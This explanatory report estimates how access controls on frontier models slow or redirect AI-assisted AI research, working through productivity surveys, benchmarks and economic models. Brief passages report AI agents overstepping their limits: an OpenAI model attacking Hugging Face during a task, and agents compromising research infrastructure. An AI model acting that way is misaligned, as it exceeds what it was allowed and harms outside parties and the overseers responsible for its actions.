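# How security controls on the strongest AI models affect the pace of AI-assisted AI research

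## The controls and the research they touch

AI companies now do much of their own research with AI. A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, writes code for the people building its successor, starts their experiments and monitors them. The same companies guard these models against theft, misuse and, increasingly, harmful actions by the models themselves. They do this partly through access controls, which are rules or mechanisms that limit who may use a model, where, and for which tasks. A company or government may adopt such a control purely for security, but the control also determines which researchers can use the strongest models and what they may do with them. It can therefore change how fast AI research goes and which topics it covers.

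Staff at AI companies often have access to a new model before the public does. This was already common in July 2025, when people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society met for the workshop reported in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and expect companies to keep some of their strongest systems in-house permanently. Internal use is slightly broader because it includes staff's use of a model after its release.

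### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics better if its training data held fewer near-copies of the same problem. A large company tests ideas like this many times a week. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and divides the work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

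She still decides whether to spend a week on duplicates rather than on some other question. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents (models that write and run code on their own for minutes or hours) by these same phases. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the total. She may well ask an agent to help with the design, such as how many small models to train and which test to give them.

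The agent next writes most of the code for the experiment. It reads the existing code, writes a filter that removes near-copies, prepares one training run with the filter and one without, and finds the bugs. Toner and colleagues found that AI helped most with engineering work of this kind. One successful researcher at their workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.

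Training runs continue overnight, and a person or an AI agent has to watch them because a crashed run leaves expensive chips idle until it restarts. Epoch AI describes the job as catching problems as they emerge and fixing them so the run can continue properly. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without human help in 79% of such monitoring tasks between August and mid-October 2026, compared with 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

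In the morning the agent scores the trained models, plots the results and suggests a next experiment, perhaps with a less strict filter. A model may also have done the grading, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". Toner and colleagues describe its use at massive scale to filter training data and mark solutions. The researcher reads the plot and decides whether to test the idea in a larger run.

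A researcher probably has several AI agents running at once. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. EconoTimes reported that the median had risen to $2,400 a day by October, though a shift to more expensive models may account for part of the rise.

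A researcher who loses access to the model can still judge what to study, but she has to build the experiments and monitor them overnight herself, one task at a time. She also has less human help than she did before she used the model. Several OpenAI teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. If she can fall back on the next-best model, she loses less but has to intervene more often. Even with the best agents, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. Changing the model that grades results causes a less obvious problem, because the new grader's scores may not be comparable with last month's.

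### What security protects

Most discussion of AI security starts from the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to protect weights from theft. It prioritised weights because training a model is expensive. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that expense and needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal.

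Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models. In a post on securing its research infrastructure, OpenAI listed them beside the weights as something to protect. They are much harder to protect than the weights. The finding about duplicate problems, for example, would fit in a sentence if it came out well. RAND noted that a model's architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer" and that many staff need to know it to do their jobs.

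Security also covers what a model does while it is running, even if its weights have not been stolen. In July 2026, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to complete a task. Such harm can come from a person who misuses legitimate access or from a model that oversteps its instructions.

A control's effect on research depends heavily on which of these assets it protects. Someone who asks a model to write a filter doesn't need to read its weights. RAND observed that most uses don't require reading the weights, so a company can put them behind an interface that resists copying and let the work continue. The exceptions are people who train the model or study its internals. Protecting secrets is more difficult, because a researcher's colleagues need the knowledge that the company wants to confine. Limits on what a running model may do directly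 restrict the agents that build and monitor experiments.

RAND sorted defences for weights into five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before:

1. Security Level 1: amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who send out mass attacks in the hope that one lands.
2. Security Level 2: professional hackers who take an opportunity when they see one but put limited effort into any single target.
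3. Security Level 3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees.
4. Security Level 4: routine operations by leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies.
5. Security Level 5: the top-priority operations of the handful of states most capable in cyberspace.

RAND includes staff among the attackers at Level 3 and places the copy-resistant interfaces at that level. The scale measures only protection against the theft of weights. RAND excluded the secrecy of source code and the misuse of legitimate access, so a company could score high on the scale and still lose its best training method when an engineer changes jobs.

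### Five kinds of access control

Access can depend on the person, the place, the task, the time, or the amount of data that leaves the building.

The most familiar controls restrict access by person. Stix and colleagues proposed that companies give staff tiered access to their most advanced internal systems according to necessity and, potentially, security clearance. Under such a scheme, one researcher might have the newest model while another team works with last year's. Access can also depend on nationality. Under US law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. If sending the technology to that country would need a licence, explaining it to a colleague from there may need one too, although permanent US residents are exempt.

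The simplest way to control where a model can be used is to keep it in a room with no outside connection. OpenAI used a less drastic version of this in August 2026, after early tests suggested that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks. It isolated the testing environments and restricted access to networks and tools. Staff could still work with Astra, but only inside research environments that met the higher security standard.

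A control by task forbids a kind of work, rather than restricting who can use a model or which model they can use. Maundrill (2026) reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused certain workloads in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet. Under a rule like that, a researcher might still ask a model to explain an error message, but she could not let it run the corrected script, and running the script is most of what makes an agent useful.

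Time-based controls make staff wait until someone has checked the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* made alignment tests, which look for harmful or unauthorised behaviour, part of deploying a model internally.

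Limits on outbound data rely on the weights being large; RAND put them at terabytes. At one megabyte a second, a single terabyte takes more than eleven days to leave, long enough for someone to notice. The researcher's plots and scripts would leave in moments at that speed, so the cap barely slows her unless she has to move a whole model to another computing cluster. It also doesn't protect algorithmic secrets, which are as small as her plots.

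Companies combine these controls. OpenAI prepared for Astra's internal use with stricter isolation and also encrypted its checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training.

### Speed and direction

The simplest way a control can affect research is by leaving someone with a weaker tool. Other controls affect how teams work together. Siloing, which splits a company's staff into groups that may not see each other's work, can keep one team from learning that another has already tried the same filter. Controls can also delay work. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections. Maundrill reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold in mid-August.

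Researchers can also respond by changing what they study. Someone who would have to wait three weeks for a secure environment may pick a question that an unrestricted model can help with today. The work may also move to another company, another country, or an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. This movement from controlled models and companies to less controlled ones is called displacement. It matters for security as much as for research, because dangerous work that is displaced still gets done.

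Some of these effects change the speed of research (how much gets done in a given time), and others change its direction (which questions and models researchers work on). The two are easy to confuse because when a project stops, it looks like a slowdown to the people who were on it, even if they have all moved to equally productive work.

OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 show how a control on the whole training service differs from one on a single model. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service on which training ran, then restored it with heavy restrictions. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra alone. It reported that over the following week the share of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%,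 while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that the other models were already using about three times as many chips as the Astra class, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

The July restrictions covered the whole training service and cut the amount of computing, while the August ones covered one class of model and mostly shifted computing to other uses. The difference in breadth probably explains this, because chips are expensive and staff who cannot use them for one purpose will find another if the rules allow it. But the evidence covers one week at one company, and the number of chips in use doesn't show much about what people learned from them. Researchers may learn less from an experiment on an older model than from the same experiment on Astra, and if so, the shift would slow research some months later.

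Research can also shift towards safety. EconoTimes reported that the number of workweeks contributed to safety and alignment work at OpenAI grew by 77% between January and September 2026. OpenAI attributed the growth to new hires, staff who changed fields and the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, so the controls explain at most part of it.

The speed of research also differs from the pace of AI progress, which is the rate at which models improve from better methods and more computing power together. OpenAI warned that progress would probably not keep up with its counts of code and experiments, because it is limited by the tasks that are hardest to automate and by the supply of chips. By the same reasoning, a control that halves a team's code output would not necessarily halve the pace of progress.

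Several kinds of evidence bear on how much access controls slow AI-assisted research, how far they redirect it, and whether the restricted work stops or goes elsewhere. Measurements of what staff achieve with newer and older models help with the first question, but they mostly concern tasks and only indirectly concern progress. Researchers can estimate how a whole company is affected when part of its staff loses a model, but the estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. Abrupt losses of access, such as the one that followed the June 2026 order against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, come closer to an experiment, but they are few and short. People in the field can describe working under tight security, though many of them have an interest in what the answers are. Longer records exist for government controls on encryption and for restrictions on materials and data in other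 sciences, where researchers have had years to track what scientists published and where they went.

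## How much the newest model adds to a researcher's output

A researcher who loses access to the newest model can usually switch to a fallback, the next-best model she may still use, so she loses only the difference between the two. Suppose she produces twice as much with the newest model as she would without AI, and 1.6 times as much with the fallback. Losing the newest model then reduces her output by a fifth, while losing all AI would halve it. Most published figures compare the newest model with no AI, so they overstate how much a control reduces output unless the reader accounts for the fallback.

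### Serial labour acceleration

Companies can mean several things when they report that AI has made their staff more productive. Ryan Greenblatt defines a precise measure, serial labour acceleration, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The piece responds to Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was using internally but had not released to the public. Serial labour acceleration is how many times faster a company's staff would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to value them equally with and without AI.

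How much the newest model adds to a researcher's output is a different question from how many extra people the company would need in place of AI. Greenblatt considers a workforce twice as large much less useful than one that works twice as fast. The question also differs from how much longer last week's work would have taken by hand, because people give agents jobs they would otherwise never have done, such as plotting every result in ten different ways. Those plots might have taken twenty times as long by hand, but having them may hardly advance the research.

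The share of code written by AI is an even worse measure. It leaves out the time people spend explaining tasks and checking results, and it covers only one part of research. It also stops being informative as it nears 100%. If staff kept writing as much code by hand as before, AI's share would be 60% when total output reached 2.5 times the old level and 88% when it reached eight times. Output would more than triple while the share rose by less than half. In practice, staff now write very little code by hand, so the share barely differs from one recent model to the next.

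Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed a better measure, the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. The index weights tasks by how long they would take a human, and it counts Claude as leading a task if Claude completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is a large change in how people work, but the index doesn't measure how fast they would work without Claude. Claude also supplied some of the ratings behind the index.

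### What staff report

Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's researchers estimated their gain from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 at 2x at the median and 2.5x at the mean. A month later, the figure for Mythos Preview was 4x. Todd describes the 4x figure as a geometric mean, an average that is less affected by very high answers, but Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the nonprofit METR, which tests frontier models, describes it as a median.

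Anthropic published the 4x figure in the system card for Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model. The company wrote that it took the result seriously and found it consistent with its own experience. It also wrote that AI was still "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress, and that the gains were more in engineering than in research judgement.

Anthropic also asked 18 researchers whether the model could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could, and four thought it would have a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. None thought this was possible for Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that fewer answers would remain favourable after further discussion with the respondents.

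Greenblatt thought a serial labour acceleration of 4x very unlikely. His own low-confidence, imprecise guess was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. He believed that reasonably well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about the question would also put the figure nearer 1.5x than 4x. He complained that Anthropic had disclosed almost nothing about the survey's design, including how the question was worded and how long people spent on it. Someone asked about "productivity" may well have considered how long last week's tasks would have taken by hand, which would produce a higher answer than Greenblatt's definition would. Todd also doubted the 4x figure, partly because he expected the heaviest AI users to be over-represented among respondents.

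Greenblatt's objection to the survey is convincing, but his alternative estimate is one person's judgement from outside the company. The two figures also date from spring 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released several stronger models since.

### From lines of code to research

Records of code don't depend on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase as they had in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa tried to estimate how much more research each person was doing as a result.

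He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, which was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. He also assumed that AI did nothing for the other half. He then applied the Cobb–Douglas function, economists' usual formula for output that depends on more than one input:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If other work stays constant and code rises eightfold, research output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.83 times.

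The obvious worry is that extra code may be worth little without extra thinking to go with it. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with a more general formula, in which he could vary how easily code substitutes for other work. The answer barely moved:

| How easily code substitutes for other work | Implied speed-up in coding, per hour | Implied share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
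|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| Moderately (elasticity 1, the Cobb–Douglas case) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| Easily (elasticity 3) | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers move their time to whatever is holding them up. To produce eight times the code anyway, they must be coding more than twenty times faster, which leaves them a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all day coding, so a much smaller speed-up accounts for the same eightfold rise. The close agreement between the two cases is partly luck, because it depends on eight being near 7.39, the square of the mathematical constant *e*, where the two effects almost cancel.

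The quality of the code matters more. AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than the code a large training run depends on, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.33x and 2.66x. AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa took 1.83 as a rough central figure, which reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold and the gain to between 1.84x and 2.08x.

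Kwa had no good way to correct for code that works but hardly matters. For example, people at METR had used agents to diagram the dependencies among all of a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method as a single sanity check. Researchers may also write more code than their work needs because doing it with AI is fun. In the other direction, if AI made the non-coding half of research even 1.3 times faster, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. Kwa settled on about 2.5x. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and only Claude had checked the mathematics.

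*Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), a LessWrong post, compares charts that OpenAI published in November. Lines of code per contributor had also risen about eightfold at OpenAI, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. A shortage of chips or a move to larger experiments could explain this. But if much of the new code never leads to an experiment, Kwa's formula overstates its contribution.

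### The trial that became hard to repeat

A randomised trial can measure AI's effect without relying on people's impressions or on the value of a line of code. In its 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned whether open-source developers could use AI on each issue (a bug or a requested feature). Kwa recounts that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had actually slowed them down by about 20%.

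The slowdown result is out of date. The developers used models from the period of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their inexperience with AI was part of the reason they were slower. But they also overestimated their relative speed by a factor of about 1.5, which is still relevant to any survey. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, their 4x would be a little under 3x. That is still far above Greenblatt's figure, so he must be assuming either that their error was larger or that they were answering a different question.

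METR hasn't been able to measure newer models in the same way, because developers are now reluctant to join a trial that forbids AI on some of their tasks. A trial could still recruit the few who are willing to work without AI, but AI probably helps them least, so the trial would underestimate the gain. In a METR survey, a wide range of engineers and researchers reported an average gain of around 2x.

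### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI has the largest published record of agents doing real research work. In a November 2026 report on the "jagged frontier", it estimated how often agents finished delegated tasks without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI reported that the rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

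Doubling an agent's success rate can more than double the time it saves, because a researcher has to check its failures as well as its successes. If a three-hour task takes half an hour to check, delegating it saves about 11 minutes on average with a 23% chance of success and about 53 minutes with a 46% chance. This example ignores failures that a little human help would fix, so the real difference is probably smaller. Part of OpenAI's improvement may also have come from the researchers, who changed what they delegated over those months and may have learned which jobs suit an agent.

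OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If respondents were comparing this with having no agents, 60 people with agents would be worth about as much as 100 without, which is equivalent to having about 1.7x the staff. By Greenblatt's reasoning, the serial labour acceleration would be lower than 1.7x. If respondents were instead comparing frontier agents with older ones, the same answer would imply a far higher value for a single generation of models.

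Usage is very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up agent bills of as much as $23,000 a day, almost ten times the median. A restriction that only slightly affected the average researcher could still badly disrupt the work of people who run many agents at once.

The newest models may also be starting to contribute research ideas. OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers it interviewed credited them to people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

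### Comparing models directly

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well different models choose experiments. It contains eight research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so the score doesn't depend on the tested model's coding ability. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip.

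For comparison, 24 human experts worked with the same coding agent but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt on each problem was the baseline. If that expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2x.

Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3x, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, while Opus 4.8 had one of 0.84x. By these figures, a researcher who had to switch from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8 would need about 2.7 times as much chip time to get the same result. The estimates for single models are imprecise. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend, which is that the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

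The quality of the final result has improved much more slowly. Performance relative to the expert doubled every 14.6 months when only a model's best final solution counted, regardless of how much computing it had used. At that rate, a model three months newer is only about 15% ahead. How much a team loses by falling back to an older model therefore depends on whether it has spare chip time. A team at the limit of its computing budget would get through half as much work, while a team that could let its experiments run longer would lose little.

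Spending more on the fallback model, Opus 5.0, can make up some of the difference. When it was made to keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became about 1.4 times as efficient and cost 53% more, though the uncertainty was wide enough to include no improvement. The estimated gain equals about six weeks of progress on the trend. With the extra thinking, Opus 5.0 was statistically indistinguishable from Opus 5.5.

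TasteVal's problems are tidier than real research, with quick and reliable scores. When the authors hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell by about half, from 1.12x to 0.54x, and the much weaker Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion, from 0.14x to 0.057x. Opus 5.0's multiplier was eight or nine times Opus 4.5's in both conditions, which is some evidence that the gap between models also exists in messier work. But TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, and none of the classified submissions contained a component new to the literature. Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the eight problems, so a researcher with that problem would have needed another model even without access controls.

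### Losing one generation

Anthropic's surveys imply that falling back from Mythos Preview to Opus 4.6 would have cut staff output by about half, and that losing AI altogether would have cut it by about three quarters. The ratio between the two answers is probably more reliable than either answer, because it stays the same if people exaggerate both by the same factor. But people may exaggerate more with a better model, because it lets them do more low-value work.

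Kwa's method gives a smaller loss. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when staff probably had Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 5.8 times in the next quarter, which Kwa associates with Mythos Preview. By the square-root formula, those figures correspond to research gains of about 1.6x and 2.4x, so going back to the Opus models would reduce research output by roughly a third, and losing all AI would reduce it by nearly 60%. Wordy code distorts the comparison between the two quarters less, because AI already wrote most of the code in both. Staff also gained practice and better tools over the period, which they would keep after losing the model, so a third is more likely too high than too low.

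Greenblatt estimated that Mythos Preview provides a serial labour acceleration of 1.55x. Losing AI altogether would therefore cut output by about 35%, so falling back to an older model must cut it by less. He gave no separate figure for Opus 4.6, but if it provided 1.3x, for instance, the loss from falling back to it would be 16%.

All three calculations concern an unusually large step between models. Todd noted that Mythos Preview appeared to represent about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results. A more ordinary release would leave a smaller gap, and a reasonable estimate seems to be that losing access to one generation would reduce a researcher's output by between a tenth and a third. How much that would slow a company's progress also depends on its supply of chips and how many people lose the model.

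METR's trial can't narrow the range, because it compared AI with no AI. OpenAI's task records cover several generations of models, but the tasks changed along with the models. A company could get a much cleaner estimate by randomly assigning staff the newest or the previous model for each task. Developers who refuse to work without AI might agree to use the previous model for some tasks.

Outsiders would still be able to publish only what the company allowed. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had access to extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence they found most informative.

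## Calculating the slowdown when some staff lose the best model

When some researchers lose access to the newest model, their company's progress falls by less than their own output does. This is because other staff may still have the model, experiments depend on chips as well as people, and part of each new model's improvement comes from training it with more computing power. A short formula can account for all three factors.

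### From faster staff to faster progress

Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt combines labour and chips in the same way that Kwa combined coding with other work:

progress in methods = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labour here means serial labour acceleration, which equals 1 without AI. Experiment compute is the computing power available for testing ideas, relative to what the company would otherwise have. Progress in methods is the rate at which the company finds better ways to train models. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the rate, and doubling labour alone raises it by 46%.

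Better methods account for about two thirds of AI progress in Greenblatt's estimate, and larger training runs for the other third. Access controls on staff don't directly change the size of training runs, so that third stays constant:

pace of AI progress = 2/3 × progress in methods + 1/3

If labour rises to 4x and compute stays the same, progress in methods rises to about 2.15x and the overall pace to about 1.75x. The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, with compute's exponent making up the remainder, and he expects the formula to hold only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. The formula also gives the pace at one moment and doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

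To double the overall pace, labour would have to rise to about 5.3x. Kwa gets a lower figure of 3.52x from the same formula, but that doubles only progress in methods. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, uses a more detailed model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model separates coding from research taste, which is skill at choosing directions and at selecting and learning from experiments. In this model, faster coding helps less and less as the company runs short of chips for its experiments. Greenblatt reads the model as requiring a labour gain of about 8x to double the overall pace. His own formula would give the same result if its labour exponent were lowered to about 0.44.

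Anthropic gave a far higher estimate of the gain needed to double its overall pace. When its staff reported a 4x gain in spring 2026, the company wrote that doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it observed. Greenblatt was very sceptical because, by his formula, a true labour gain of 40x would make progress more than five times as fast. Anthropic may have meant only that the gain staff reported in surveys would have to reach 40x, which is a different claim if staff exaggerate their gains.

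More recent evidence favours the higher estimates of the labour gain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3x to 3x) and attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues interpret this as a 1.7x speed-up due to AI. Their model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance, even with its most aggressive settings. By Greenblatt's formula, a 1.7x speed-up would require a labour gain of about 3.7x.

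Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a still larger gain. She reasons that for overall progress to double, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and she widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. If labour and chips matter about equally, the labour gain must be the square of that, or 4x to 9x. Staff have also already found the easier ideas, so keeping up the new pace may now take a gain of about 10x. Anthropic staff informally report about 12x.

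### If 40% of staff lose the newest model

Suppose that 40% of a company's research staff have to use the fallback model while the rest keep the newest one. The 40% is invented for this example. Suppose also that experiment compute stays constant and labour adds up linearly, so the company's labour gain is the average across its staff.

The low case compares Greenblatt's 1.55x for the newest model with an assumed 1.3x for the fallback. The high case compares the 4x and 2x that Anthropic's staff reported for two successive models.

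| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Labour before | 1.55 | 4 |
| Labour after | 0.6 × 1.55 + 0.4 × 1.3 = 1.45 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2 |
| Methods before | 1.55^0.55 = 1.273 | 4^0.55 = 2.144 |
| Methods after | 1.45^0.55 = 1.227 | 3.2^0.55 = 1.896 |
| Overall pace before | 2/3 × 1.273 + 1/3 = 1.182 | 2/3 × 2.144 + 1/3 = 1.762 |
| Overall pace after | 2/3 × 1.227 + 1/3 = 1.151 | 2/3 × 1.896 + 1/3 = 1.597 |
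| Slowdown | 2.6% | 9.4% |

In the high case, the 40% of staff who are affected lose half their output, so the company loses 20% of its labour. Progress in methods slows by only about 12% because it also depends on chips, and the overall pace slows by about 9% because training runs keep growing.

In the high case, the slowdown is about 5% with a labour exponent of 0.3, about 7% with 0.44 (the value that matches the AI Futures Project's 8x), and about 12% with 0.7. In a model where AI contributes less to the overall pace, losing some of that AI also does less damage.

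The slowdown depends much more on the ratio between the two models' speedups than on whether AI makes staff 4x or 10x as fast, which is disputed. If the newest model made staff 10x as fast and the fallback 5x, the slowdown would be about 10%, barely more than with 4x and 2x. It could not exceed 11.5% at any speedup, as long as the fallback gives half the speedup of the newest model and only 40% of staff have to use it. If falling back one ordinary generation reduces a researcher's output by between a tenth and a third, and the newest model makes staff 4x as fast, the company slows by about 2% to 6%.

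### Teams that depend on each other

Averaging the labour gains assumes that a team with the newest model can make up for one without it. Economists call inputs substitutes if more of one can replace the other, as with butter and margarine in Kwa's example, and complements if each needs the other, as with left and right shoes. If one team prepares training data and another designs the experiments that use it, the two teams' work is probably complementary to some extent, because extra experiment designs don't help much if the data arrives late.

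With perfect complements, the slowest team sets the pace, so the whole company works as if everyone had the fallback. In the high case, labour drops from 4 to 2, and progress in methods falls to 2^0.55, or 1.464. The overall pace falls to 2/3 × 1.464 + 1/3 = 1.309, about 26% below the original 1.762. In the low case, the same assumption gives a slowdown of about 7%.

Intermediate cases are more realistic. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one team's work replaces another's, from zero for perfect complements upwards:

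| How easily teams can replace each other | Company's labour gain | Slowdown in the high case |
|---|---|---|
| Fully (labour adds up linearly) | 3.20x | 9% |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 3.03x | 11% |
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 2.86x | 14% |
| Not at all (the slowest team sets the pace) | 2.00x | 26% |

Kwa's work on coding offers some evidence against the last row. If coding and other research tasks were perfect complements and had each taken half of researchers' time, even infinitely fast coding could only have doubled the amount of code, because the other tasks would have limited the pace. Code per person at Anthropic rose eightfold, and Kwa infers an elasticity of at least 0.5. He studied two kinds of work by the same people, and separate teams may find it harder to cover for one another, but 9% to 14% still seems more likely than 26%.

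Who loses access can matter more than how many people do. With perfect complements, the slowdown would be 26% even if the affected team were only 5% of staff, as long as everyone else had to wait for that team. This could be true of the people who keep the training system running. In a less extreme case, where the affected 40% of staff normally did 60% of the valuable work and labour still added up linearly, the slowdown in the high case would be about 14% rather than 9%. A company that plans a control in advance can exempt essential teams or move people between teams. An abrupt order, like the one against Anthropic in June 2026, leaves little time for this, so the slowdown in the first weeks may be closer to the figures at the bottom of the table.

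### Moving chips to the staff who keep access

The 9% slowdown already assumes that the company reallocates its chips well, giving more to the researchers who still have the newest model. In the high case, the unaffected 60% of staff supply three quarters of the remaining labour (2.4 out of 3.2), so they should get three quarters of the experiment compute. If each team instead kept chips in proportion to its headcount, and the teams' results added up, the slowdown would be about 10%, only about one percentage point more.

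Giving the unaffected staff all the chips would be a mistake, because the other 40% would contribute nothing and overall progress would slow by about 20%. Researchers with a fallback model still contribute more than enough to justify the chips they use.

The slowdown depends more on how labour and compute combine than on who gets the compute, and the evidence on how they combine is contradictory. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two from data on AI companies. Their baseline model suggested that labour and compute were strong substitutes. When they allowed for experiments growing along with the largest training runs, the estimate fell to roughly zero, which would make the two near-perfect complements. The data were limited, especially on research compute and wages.

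If labour and chips were perfect substitutes, with the same weights as in Greenblatt's formula, the slowdown in the high case would be 14%. If they were perfect complements and chips were already the limiting factor, there would be no slowdown. Researchers who are waiting for chips anyway lose little by preparing their experiments more slowly. Complementarity between people and chips can therefore reduce the damage from a control, even though complementarity between teams increases it.

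A company may also change how much computing power it gives to experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, because otherwise they cannot test their extra ideas. He calculates that after allowing for this, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's figure of 80%.

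The same incentive would lead a company to cut experiment compute after losing access. If the company in the high case cut it by 20%, matching the fall in its labour, the slowdown would grow from 9% to 16%. This overstates the loss, since the company would use those chips for something else, perhaps a larger training run. But it is more reasonable to assume fixed compute for the first few weeks of a control than for a full year.

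Buying more chips could offset the lost labour. In the high case, about 31% more experiment compute would restore progress in methods to its old rate. Kwa notes that compute has been tripling every year, and at that rate a 31% increase takes about three months. This would not close the gap with an unrestricted competitor, because its chip supply would be growing too.

### Delays and later models

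If a control makes all staff wait for the newest model, the slowdown depends on how soon another model replaces it. Epoch AI's record of successive leading models lists GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23 and Claude Fable 5 on June 9, intervals of about seven weeks. These are public release dates from two companies, so they are only a rough guide to when each company's staff got a better model. Anthropic, for instance, began using Mythos Preview internally on February 24, six weeks before announcing it, according to a footnote in an August 2026 update by the AI Futures Project.

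If a safety check delays internal use by one week in a seven-week cycle, all staff use the fallback for that week. In the high case, the company works 26% more slowly that week, or just under 4% more slowly averaged over the cycle. In the low case, the average is about 1%. If research stopped altogether for that week, the company would lose 14% of the cycle. In the high case, making everyone wait about two and a half weeks for each model would slow the company as much as permanently denying 40% of staff access.

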